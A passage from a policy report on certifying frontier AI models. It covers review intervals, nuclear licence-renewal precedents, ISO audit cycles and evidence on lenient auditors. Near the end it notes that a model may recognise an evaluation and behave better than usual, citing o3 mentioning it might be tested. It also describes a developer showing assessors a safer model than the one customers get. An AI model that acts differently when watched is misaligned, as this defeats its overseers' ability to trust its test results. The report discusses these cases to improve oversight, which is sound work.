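| 1 year | 5 | 2 |
| 4 years | 16.25 | 4.25 |

Good triggers cut the lowest achievable cost in half, from 4 to 2, even though the assessor visits only half as often. The choice between six months and a year matters much less than the choice between a year and four years. Four years would be the best interval only if triggers caught more than 98% of events, which would be hard to achieve in a system that depends on developers reporting their own problems.

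Because of the square root, the best interval only halves if undetected events turn out to be four times as harmful as expected. A regulator can therefore misjudge h by quite a wide margin and still choose a tolerable period.

The formula's most serious omission is catastrophic harm. It treats harm as a steady yearly sum to be weighed against the assessor's fees. If a single missed event could help someone start an epidemic, a low average is not very reassuring, and the next review cannot undo the damage. For such risks, it would make more sense to limit how long an event could go unnoticed, whatever the reviews cost.

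The formula also doesn't account for correlated events. One published jailbreak might defeat the safeguards of several companies' models in the same week. The average number of undetected events could stay the same, but the bad weeks would be much worse, and every developer would need the same few assessors at once. Triggers also fail together, because a reporting system that misses one case of a certain kind of misuse may miss every case of it. A q of 75% could therefore mean that the system detects every case of most kinds of problems and none of the rest.

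The formula generously assumes that a review finds every problem and that the developer fixes them all the same day. Less obviously, it also assumes that the model stays in use indefinitely. With the numbers above and good triggers, it recommends a yearly review, but for a model retired after 15 months, that review would cost 1 and prevent only 0.5 of harm in the remaining three months. Even a review halfway through the model's life would prevent less than 0.8, so on these numbers a short-lived model with triggers this good would need no scheduled review. Without triggers, a review at the halfway point would prevent about 3.1 of harm, well above its cost.

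So the case for short validity periods is strongest where triggers are weak. Triggers for frontier AI are fairly weak at present, but the strength of the case also depends on λ and q, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

### Different intervals for different parts

A single interval suits a company poorly because its management changes over years while its filters change overnight. Brundage and colleagues would therefore divide the work into periodic audits, reviews after particular events and continuous monitoring. The monitoring would include checking how the model responds to customers' software and whether its settings have drifted from those the auditor approved.

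The formula supports this division because both the cost of a check and the rate of events differ from part to part. Suppose h is still 2 and there are no triggers. If a governance review costs 1 and something important changes in governance once every two years, the best interval between reviews is about 17 months. If an automated check of the model's settings costs 0.01 and the settings change in some relevant way 50 times a year, the best interval is about five days. No single validity period would suit both parts, though these numbers are also invented.

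Continuous monitoring requires a lasting connection between the auditor and the developer's systems, which creates a security risk. An automated check also detects only what someone designed it to detect. It would probably detect that a filter had been switched off, but would be much less likely to detect that the filter had stopped working against a new kind of attack. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that auditors can repeat them as systems change, but still see a need for people to carry out deep assessments.

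Developers already report on risk more often than the AI Act requires certificates to be renewed. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice generally update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months.

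Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most serious risks, developers also run lighter evaluations between these updates, at "trigger points" they choose themselves. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a wider group of users or a new tool. If the results are worrying, the developer broadens the assessment or repeats it in full.

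A cycle of three to six months seems about right for models that last 15 months. It would produce two to four reports after the first while there was still time to act on them. But a report is weaker than a renewal, because no certificate lapses if the report contains bad news.

The requirements also need updating, and their review cycle is longer. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At METR's rate, the time horizon of the leading models would grow about 100-fold between reviews.

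### Certifying a family of models

The shortage of assessors limits how often full assessments can be done. Anthropic listed 16 active models in early December 2026. With a six-month validity period, the company alone would need 32 renewals a year, not counting new releases.

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. A tester who began a two-week time-horizon evaluation of 3.7 Flash on its release day would have finished six days before 3.8 Flash came out. A full safety assessment would presumably take longer, because a time-horizon evaluation covers only one kind of capability.

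One solution is to certify a family of related models. The assessor examines one member in full and then tests each new member only where it differs. A smaller version of a certified model might need new tests of its refusals, because shrinking a model can weaken them, but the assessor would not have to inspect the developer's incident procedures again. The AI Act's supplements for changes to a certified system work in a similar way.

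The Code of Practice already contains much of what this would require. Developers need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For each risk, a new model can also qualify as a "similarly safe or safer model" when compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. To qualify, it must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about. The model's scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher than the reference model's. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

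This should work well for small and cheap models, which make up a large share of releases. It will rarely help with new flagships, which companies release because they score higher. A model that is better at biology or at finding software flaws fails the benchmark condition for the risks that worry people most, and would need a full assessment of those risks. That seems right, and it would let assessors spend most of their time on the models that advance the frontier.

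Even if each version of a model is almost the same as the one before, version 10 may have little in common with the version that was assessed. A certifying body could guard against this by comparing each new version with the last fully assessed one instead of its immediate predecessor, and by requiring a new full assessment after a set time or number of versions.

Family certificates also share any flaws in the reference model's tests. If a researcher shows that those tests missed a dangerous capability, every certificate that relied on them comes into doubt at once. A register of which models depend on which assessment would at least let the certifying body find the affected models quickly.

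## Renewal reviews and the nuclear precedent

When a certificate comes up for renewal, the assessor has to decide how much of the first assessment to repeat. The least demanding renewal covers only what has changed since then. A broader one also includes a check for deterioration in unchanged parts. The most demanding covers the whole safety argument again, including conclusions that seemed secure the first time.

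The assessor also needs to know whether to apply the original requirements or the current ones. The developer would prefer the original requirements, because it could plan for them. But a buyer who saw a newly renewed certificate would probably assume that the model met the current ones.

Nuclear regulators have dealt with both questions for decades, in two quite different ways. France and many other countries review the whole plant every ten years and compare it with current standards. The United States extends a plant's licence after a review centred on ageing and leaves most other matters to year-round oversight.

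### The ten-yearly review

The usual model for a full review is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA safety guides are advisory unless a country makes them binding.

The operator and the regulator first agree in writing what the review will cover and which standards it will use. They also set a cut-off date and leave later standards and findings for the next review, because a review that takes several years might otherwise never end.

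The operator's teams then work through 14 topics, which the guide calls safety factors. The table groups them and adds a rough equivalent for a frontier model.

| Group | Safety factors | Rough equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Design; actual condition of equipment; proof that equipment works in accident conditions; ageing | The deployed configuration, and whether it still matches the one the assessor approved |
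| Safety analysis | Analysis of set accidents; estimates of accident probability; hazards such as floods | Capability tests, attacks on the safeguards, and known threats |
| Performance and feedback | The plant's own record; experience elsewhere and new research | Records of misuse, other developers' incidents, and new research |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning | Who can approve a change or shut the model down, and how fast |
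| Environment | Radiological impact | Harm to people who never use the model |

For each factor, the team records where the plant does well and where it falls short of current standards. For equipment, EPRI's *PSR Safety Factors*, a guide from an American research institute for the electricity industry, has the team determine the actual condition of each important part and check whether the assumptions behind its design will hold until the next review. If there is serious doubt that they will, the team proposes more inspections, further analysis or a replacement.

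The next step is the global assessment, which considers all the findings together. One team might report that a backup pump is old but adequate, and another that its room could flood slightly more often than the designers expected. Neither finding is alarming alone, but together they could mean that the pump would fail in the emergency that requires it. The global assessment also has to determine whether the plant can run safely until the next review.

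Finally, the operator lists improvements with a date for each, and the regulator reviews the list. An old plant does not have to match a new one in every respect. EPRI's *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)* describes one aim as finding improvements that would be beneficial "at justifiable cost". The operator and regulator therefore use current standards to identify where the plant falls short, then decide which shortfalls are worth fixing.

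### France's fourth review of its oldest reactors

According to ASN (2021), then France's nuclear safety authority, the government authorises a nuclear plant for an unlimited time, but the plant undergoes an in-depth review every ten years. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the fourth review is especially important because the reactors had a design life of 40 years.

The oldest group is 32 reactors of about 900 megawatts each, which entered commercial service between 1977 and 1988. Because the reactors are so alike, ASN and EDF, the company that runs them, first settled the questions common to all 32. EDF's plan for the review dates from January 2014, according to ASN's *Décision n° 2021-DC-0706* (2021), and ASN ruled in February 2021, seven years later. Each reactor also has its own inspection, public inquiry and final decision.

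EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2020* says the work would bring the reactors as close as possible to the safety level of the EPR, a much newer design. The upgrades include equipment to cool a melted core and keep it inside the reactor building, extra cooling for the pools that hold spent fuel, and emergency supplies that can survive extreme floods and earthquakes.

Tricastin 1, in the Rhône valley, was the first reactor to go through the process. EDF shut it down on 1 June 2019 and restarted it on 19 December. It had been back in operation for more than three years when, in 2023, it became the first French reactor approved to run beyond 40 years. Some improvements come later still, so ASN's timetable extends to the fifth year after the shutdown.

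A reactor can therefore pass its review with part of the list unfinished, so somebody has to check that the operator completes the work. World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors* reports that EDF must publish its progress every year and must also report whether it and its contractors have enough industrial capacity to meet the deadlines. This seems sensible when dozens of reactors need similar work at about the same time.

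The cost of the review alone is hard to isolate. In 2020 EDF estimated that its refurbishment programme would cost €49.4 billion from 2014 to 2025. That figure covers the whole French fleet and includes replacing worn-out equipment, which EDF would have had to do under any system of regulation. The regulator has since repeated the review for 20 larger reactors, and World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years* reports that they too can keep operating.

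### Licence renewal in the United States

American law limits a reactor licence to 40 years but allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to renew it. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, says the limit "was adopted for antitrust and financial reasons". But the plants' designers had 40 years in mind, and the NRC worried that they might not have fully considered how the equipment would age after that.

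The renewal rules (10 CFR Part 54) date from 1991 and took roughly their present form in 1995. Each renewal can add at most 20 years. The operator must show how it will manage ageing in long-lived parts that do their job without moving. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) lists the reactor vessel, concrete containment, cables and piping. The operator must also redo any calculations that assumed a fixed service life, such as estimates of how brittle the vessel's steel will become.

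The NRC concentrated on these parts because ordinary monitoring reveals little about them. A worn pump usually performs badly in its regular tests, but a buried pipe can corrode for years without any outward sign. The NRC saw no reason to reopen the rest of the safety case at renewal, so the plant's other requirements carry over into the new licence.

Those requirements differ somewhat from the ones that applied when the plant opened, because the NRC can add to them. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits its power to do so. The rule applies when the NRC wants an approved plant to change its equipment or procedures because of a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. The NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

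The NRC does not need to pass this cost test if the plant is breaking a rule that already applies to it, or if the public would otherwise lack "adequate protection", the legal minimum. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC relied on adequate protection when it ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power. If an improvement is worthwhile but meets neither condition, the NRC has to justify imposing it, whereas in France it can go on the operator's list as part of the ten-yearly review.

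#### Is continuous oversight enough?

The NRC has considered the international approach and concluded that the American system already achieves the same goals. As EPRI summarises the argument, the NRC reviews plants thoroughly before they open, while they operate and before it extends their licences. Inspectors based at the plants can raise a problem in year three rather than wait for a review in year ten. A regulator that continually finds and fixes problems should also have fewer left to find in a ten-year review.

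This argument is good for faults but less convincing for rising standards, because day-to-day oversight mostly checks whether a plant meets its own requirements. Nobody is required to compare the plant with a modern one and consider all the differences together. The backfit rule can make this worse if the NRC examines improvements one at a time, because five modest changes might each fail to offer a substantial benefit even though together they would.

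It would be helpful to know which approach has prevented more accidents, but severe accidents are too rare in either country to say.

#### Approvals, refusals and review times

The NRC has renewed the licences of nearly all operating American plants, allowing them to run for 60 years instead of 40. Joule Post counts 25 reactors now licensed to run for 80 years, 16 of them approved for this in the 18 months to June 2026.

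The NRC does not appear to have refused any renewal on safety grounds. It came closest to a refusal in 2022, when it took back the second extension for Turkey Point in Florida because of a gap in the environmental review. It restored the extension in 2024. The lack of refusals is only weak evidence that the reviews are too easy, because an operator can fix problems during the review, and the owner of a plant in poor condition may close it instead of applying.

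Reviews have become much faster. Indian Point, near New York City, applied in 2007 and got its renewal in 2018, after a long fight with opponents including New York State. In 2026 the reviews of the Hatch and Robinson plants took 12 months or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The NRC describes the Robinson review as its fastest ever. An NRC official said that one year is now the target for good applications without complications.

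#### Longer licences and fewer reviews

An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider how long renewed licences should last. That July the NRC extended the term of certificates for reactor designs, which are approvals that many plants can share, from 15 years to 40. It argued that safety would not suffer because it could still impose new requirements if a problem emerged during that time.

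The July 2026 proposal would also let the NRC renew operating licences for up to 40 years at a time. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises the whole package. The NRC expects the package to save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion. It planned to publish the final rule in December 2026.

The NRC called renewal "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what it knew about ageing when it chose the 20-year limit in 1991. It now says that experience has revealed no fundamental gaps that operators could not deal with. Most American reactors have already run for more than 40 years, but the NRC's current guidance on ageing covers only 80 years of operation. The proposal could eventually take some plants to 100 or 120 years, and their operators would have to consider whether the guidance needed supplementing.

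The proposal would also let an operator apply at any time during its current licence, instead of only in the last 20 years. In principle, an operator could apply in a plant's fifth year for an extension covering years 40 to 80. The last renewal review would then begin 75 years before the licence ended. The operator would have to update the renewed licence before the extension started, and inspections would continue throughout. But the regulator would lose its main scheduled opportunity to reconsider what the inspections should check.

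Outside experts may also have a smaller part in renewals. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that would focus its independent safety committee on novel and safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The change ends the committee's mandatory review of licence renewals, according to an investment newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). The public could comment on the rule until 17 December.

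### A frontier model due for renewal

A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches would differ for AI. Suppose that in January 2028 an assessor certified a model for one year. Certification required that the model be unable to break into a well-defended computer network, and it could not do so in the tests used at the time. Its filters blocked 95% of a standard set of jailbreaks.

By January 2029 the model has not changed, but better software for running AI agents lets it break into the test network in three out of ten attempts. The developer's newer models have a filter that stops 99% of the same jailbreaks.

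An assessor using the IAEA's approach would run the new network test and compare the old filter with the new one. The old filter lets through five times as many jailbreaks. That may not have mattered much when the model seemed unable to break into a network, but it matters now. The global assessment is meant to catch such combinations. The assessor might renew the certificate on condition that the developer installs the new filter within 30 days and cuts the model's access to outside networks until then. If the new filter did not work with the old model, the developer would have to reduce the risk another way or retire the model.

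An assessor who closely followed the American approach would first check whether anything had deteriorated. The model would probably pass the old network test again, since neither the model nor the test had changed. The filter would still stop 95% of the old jailbreaks. The new test and the new filter would count as new requirements, and the certifying body would have to justify imposing them.

In this case it probably could, because a model that breaks into networks three times out of ten might well fall below any reasonable minimum. But the evidence comes from the new test, which the renewal did not require. The American approach would work only if someone, perhaps a government institute, was already running new tests on old models.

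A better way to apply the American reasoning to AI is to focus renewal on what is hardest to see in normal operation, as the NRC does when it reviews a plant's parts. For a frontier model, this would include capabilities that nobody has yet elicited, which may leave no trace in the usage logs. New capability tests would then be the most important part of the renewal, and the assessor could leave refusal rates and other easily measured properties to routine monitoring.

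The NRC's proposal would let operators use risk estimates to decide which parts need an ageing review, but they could not leave out a part solely because parts of that kind had been reliable so far. This is because new kinds of damage might appear, or known kinds might progress faster than expected. Likewise, a year without a known cyberattack would be a poor reason to skip the network test.

### Should an older model keep its older standard?

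The developer in the invented case might complain that the rules had changed, but this complaint is weak for the network test. The requirement in both 2028 and 2029 was that the model could not break into a well-defended network, and the better test shows that the model never met it. The complaint would be stronger if the requirement had been to score below 10% on a particular test, because changing the test would then change the requirement. It is therefore better to base requirements on what a model can do than on its score.

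The filter is different because a developer that met the 2028 standard did nothing wrong, and nobody misled the buyer. The assessor is now asking for more protection than anyone expected when the model came out, so it seems fair to consider the cost and allow some time. This suggests that at renewal the assessor should always use current tests, and should require current safeguards where practicable.

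The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already includes the first half of this rule. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, so developers who follow it must update their methods as the field improves.

EU law is more lenient towards older products. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect generally need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by a deadline. General-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and many will be retired before then.

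The strongest reason to insist on newer safeguards is that attackers can choose between models. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try every model on the market and use the most permissive one that is capable enough. Excellent filters on a developer's new model therefore achieve much less if an older model with similar skills is still on sale with poor filters. Nuclear reactors are different, because an old reactor in one town does not make a new reactor in another town less safe.

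This reasoning matters less once attackers can easily get a stronger model without safeguards. Many older models are also harmless enough that a better filter would mostly annoy their users. An exemption for older safeguards could therefore make sense when current tests show that a model is below a dangerous level of capability, but a model's age alone is weak evidence of whether it should qualify.

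A cost test like the one in the backfit rule would also favour models close to retirement. A new filter, like a late review, may not prevent enough harm to justify its cost if the developer plans to retire the model in three months.

That result may be reasonable, but it would let the developer avoid the upgrade by announcing a retirement date and then postponing it. To prevent this, the certifying body could end the certificate on the announced date and require the new filter before agreeing to any extension.

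### Where reactors are a poor guide

The steel of a reactor vessel becomes brittle over decades in a way that engineers can measure and predict, so an operator can plan inspections many years ahead. A model's parameters do not physically deteriorate, so an American-style ageing plan, which relies on spotting gradual decline before it becomes dangerous, would give little warning of a new jailbreak.

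The nuclear timetables are also much too slow for AI models. France spent seven years on the common part of its fourth review. Even the NRC's new one-year target would use up most of a typical model's 15-month commercial life. Reviewers would have to finish a full review of a model within weeks, which probably means testing only the most serious risks in depth and relying on existing evidence for the rest.

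Family certificates could be extended to products built on the same model if assessors adopted the French division between common and individual questions and examined each product only for what is specific to it. But ASN had only 32 reactors of this type to inspect, all run by one company. No assessor could visit every business that has connected a popular model to its own data and tools, so most would have to go without an individual review.

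AI models, however, are usually far easier to upgrade than reactors. EDF had to shut down Tricastin 1 for half a year, whereas a developer can often put a new filter in front of every copy of a model it hosts without interrupting service. Cost is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving an old model unchanged. It is still a serious consideration when the improvement requires retraining, because the retrained model may behave differently and need a new assessment.

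## Whether repeat audits become a formality

Between the first assessment and the renewal, a certifying body usually relies on surveillance audits. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had its first surveillance audit for AI management in November 2025 and announced that it had passed with no findings. This may mean that AWS manages its AI services well, but auditors who did not look hard would also have reported no findings. Research on factories, restaurants and medical devices suggests that what auditors report depends partly on who pays them, how well they know the client and whether anyone checks their work.

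### The three-year cycle

Certificates for management systems generally follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for the bodies that issue them. In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready. In the second, they look for evidence that the company does what it promises in those documents. This takes about one to three weeks for an AI management system, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The certificate then lasts three years, with two yearly surveillance audits and a full recertification audit before it expires.

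European Accreditation (2019), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, says certifying bodies must carry out at least one audit every calendar year. If an audit slips into the next year, the certifying body must treat the delay as exceptional and record the reason, and it may suspend the certificate in the meantime.

Some certifying bodies have tried issuing one-year certificates instead, partly to ensure that clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation (2026) ruled that this breaks the standard, because the certificate has to show the three-year cycle. A certification scheme can set a different cycle, so shorter certificates for AI management are possible, but a certifying body could not decide on its own to issue them.

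Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, and minor otherwise. PJR, an American certifying body, gives a company six months after a stage-two audit to correct any major nonconformity and have PJR verify the correction. For a minor one, PJR only needs to have accepted the company's plan by then. A company that misses the deadline has to repeat stage two.

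A certifying body can suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails the requirements, refuses an audit or asks for a suspension. BSI, a British certifying body, then treats the certificate as temporarily invalid and says so in its public client directory. TUV USA's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* (2024) gives the company six months to prove it has fixed the problem before it loses the certificate. Having the accreditation body watch an audit is one of the few routine checks on auditors, and the National Certification Body of Jamaica lists refusing to allow this as another ground for suspension.

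Nobody appears to publish the total number of suspended AI management certificates. The figure would be hard to interpret, since it would include both companies with dangerous failings and companies that had asked for the suspension themselves.

### How the cycle carries over to AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, uses the same three-year cycle. In surveillance audits, auditors concentrate on how the company operates, evaluates and improves its management system, and they check a sample of its controls. They might ask whether the company assessed a new model's risks and who approved its release, but they do not have to find out whether the model will help someone build a weapon.

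The certificate covers an organisation's management, but companies sometimes describe it as though it covered the model. When IBM announced certification for its Granite models, a vice president called Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". A developer could replace its whole range of models between the first audit and recertification, since the typical commercial model lasts about 15 months.

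In July 2025, ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that certify AI management (ISO, 2025). Its final draft requires auditors to understand AI techniques and the client's line of business. It also bars a certifying body from advising its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from doing their internal audits. This deals with one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifying body.

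The draft bases the length of an audit partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. That may suit a bank with a large data team, but it could leave auditors too little time at a frontier developer where AI agents do much of the work, because the agents are not counted.

### Certified companies that change little

The best evidence on whether certified companies follow a management standard comes from ISO 14001, which covers environmental management and uses the same audit cycle. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), they found that certified facilities performed better than uncertified ones if they had implemented the standard well, but not if they had put little time or money into maintaining their systems. Across the whole sample, certified and uncertified facilities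 did not differ significantly, so a buyer would have learned little about pollution from the certificate alone.

*ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), an interview study by the Canadian management researcher Olivier Boiral, compares certified companies to students who care more about the diploma than the course. The companies put their records in order shortly before the auditor arrives, much as students cram for an exam. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but they help explain how a company can pass every audit without changing much between them.

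A company that seeks a certificate because of outside pressure may still follow the standard in practice. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek companies during the economic crisis, argues that the intensity of outside pressure affects how far companies build the standard into their daily work, though the relationship may not be linear. So it may matter whether an AI company's customers ask only to see the certificate or also ask what the auditors found.

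Some evidence points the other way. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) examined nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and among the survivors, sales, jobs and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly. But some of these benefits could arise even if the audits were a formality. Customers may buy more from a supplier because it has a certificate, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek one, which matching can only partly correct for.

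### What makes auditors report less

Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if one of them had audited the factory before, if the team was all male, if it had less experience or training, and if the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

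Auditors were not assigned at random, so the factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. A returning auditor might also find less because the factory had fixed the problems found last time. Still, the pattern should worry anyone designing a surveillance scheme, because under the ISO cycle the company normally pays the auditor, who has often audited it before.

Auditors' findings can also depend on their schedules. Ibáñez and Toffel studied thousands of American food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). Inspectors cited fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day and when an inspection risked making them finish late. They cited slightly more after visiting an establishment that had done badly.

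Even when tests of an AI model are automated, the people who read the transcripts get tired. An assessor could reduce this problem with little extra effort by having people review the transcripts on the most dangerous capabilities first and giving a sample of the later ones to a rested reviewer.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French authorities uncovered the fraud when they investigated in 2010.

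Eight clean audits gave almost no protection because PIP could hide the evidence before every visit. Repeating an audit helps if each visit has some independent chance of finding the problem. If each visit had a 20% chance of exposing the fraud, eight visits would have had an 83% chance. But PIP's concealment may have kept the chance close to zero at each visit, in which case the combined chance was also very low.

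Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, since a company making thousands of implants has to buy a lot of approved gel. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty at the time to check such records, test devices or make unannounced visits. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, but an auditor who has been successfully deceived lacks that evidence, and TÜV said that it too had been deceived.

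The EU then made unannounced audits compulsory. The European Commission now proposes to reserve them for cases with a specific cause. This would remove the check PIP's customers needed, because nobody had given TÜV a specific cause.

A dishonest AI developer could do something similar by giving the assessor a well-protected model and serving customers a cheaper one with weaker filters. An assessor who only tested the model the developer supplied would miss this. Records of which version answered customers' requests could serve the same purpose as PIP's purchase records.

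### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to improve third-party audits. It reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules already included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

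A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in the study to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

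- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

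Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the two. The table shows the results. The last two rows are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Measurements | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
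| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' readings within the limit, all pollutants | about 85% | about 67% |
| Repeat readings within the limit, all pollutants | about 56% | about 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported far more plants as compliant than the repeat measurements supported. They favoured readings just under the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Assuming that auditors never reported a compliant plant as a violator, about a third of "compliant" readings were false under the old system, compared with about 8% under the new one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

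Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants in the new system. Better auditors therefore do not explain the difference, since the same firm could be honest or lenient depending on the rules.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

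The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them, but there are clues. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, even though actual pollution was probably falling. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too.

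Each change probably depends on the others to work. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor may profit from a reputation for leniency even if sometimes caught misreporting. Auditors who are paid more can still invent readings if nobody checks their work.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a parallel experiment with the same regulator, and its results suggest that more visits alone would have achieved little. The experiment doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants by adding visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on those they chose themselves.

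Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water or electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. A frontier developer that risks losing only a voluntary certificate has much less reason to improve when its auditors become more honest.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

The new American rules for AI audits mostly keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party", so the developer picks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and say other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

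One option is for an independent body to collect a levy from developers, set the fees and assign the auditors. A few large companies would still supply most of the money and might together press for lower fees or milder standards, but none could punish a particular auditor for an unfavorable report.

The shortage of auditors limits random assignment more than it limits central payment. If only two teams can properly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one has a conflict of interest, the other is the only choice. Central payment would still help, because that team would not have to please the developer to get its fee.

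The fee must also cover the actual cost of the audit, which can be high. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they used AI to help read about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage alone. An auditor on a small fixed fee would be tempted to read only a few transcripts.

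Developers can influence auditors through access as well as money. An AI assessor needs early access to new models and may worry that it will be denied access next time if it publishes harsh findings. A central payment system would therefore work much better if assessors also had a legal right of access.

Regularly rotating auditors is easier to arrange but probably achieves less. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with the same plant, but false reporting was still widespread because each new auditor wanted to please the plant as much as the last one did. Rotation also loses an auditor's knowledge of a developer's systems, which is hard to replace when there are few experts and systems differ between developers.

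The market for AI management certificates is already fairly concentrated. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, also certified IBM's Granite models and Oracle. Other certifying bodies offer the service too, including BSI (2026), which is accredited for it in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Replacing the lead auditor at each renewal while keeping one experienced colleague would give the team a fresh view without making it start again.

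### Surprise checks and repeated tests

Unannounced visits are harder to organise at an AI company than at a restaurant. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may need time to vet the visitors, find staff to supervise them and prepare secure computers, and might have to interrupt a training run. They also note that surprise adds little if what is being reviewed is hard to fake at short notice.

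An assessor can often audit a model that is already on sale without visiting the developer. The assessor can buy ordinary access under a name the developer will not recognise and check whether the filters work as certified. This is cheap, and it tests what customers receive. The developer's terms of use may forbid such tests, so the certification contract should explicitly allow them.

A model may recognise an audit as a test even when its developer had no warning. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test about 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, which would make the result too favourable. Assessors could make their requests look more like ordinary use, or examine records of real use while protecting customers' privacy.

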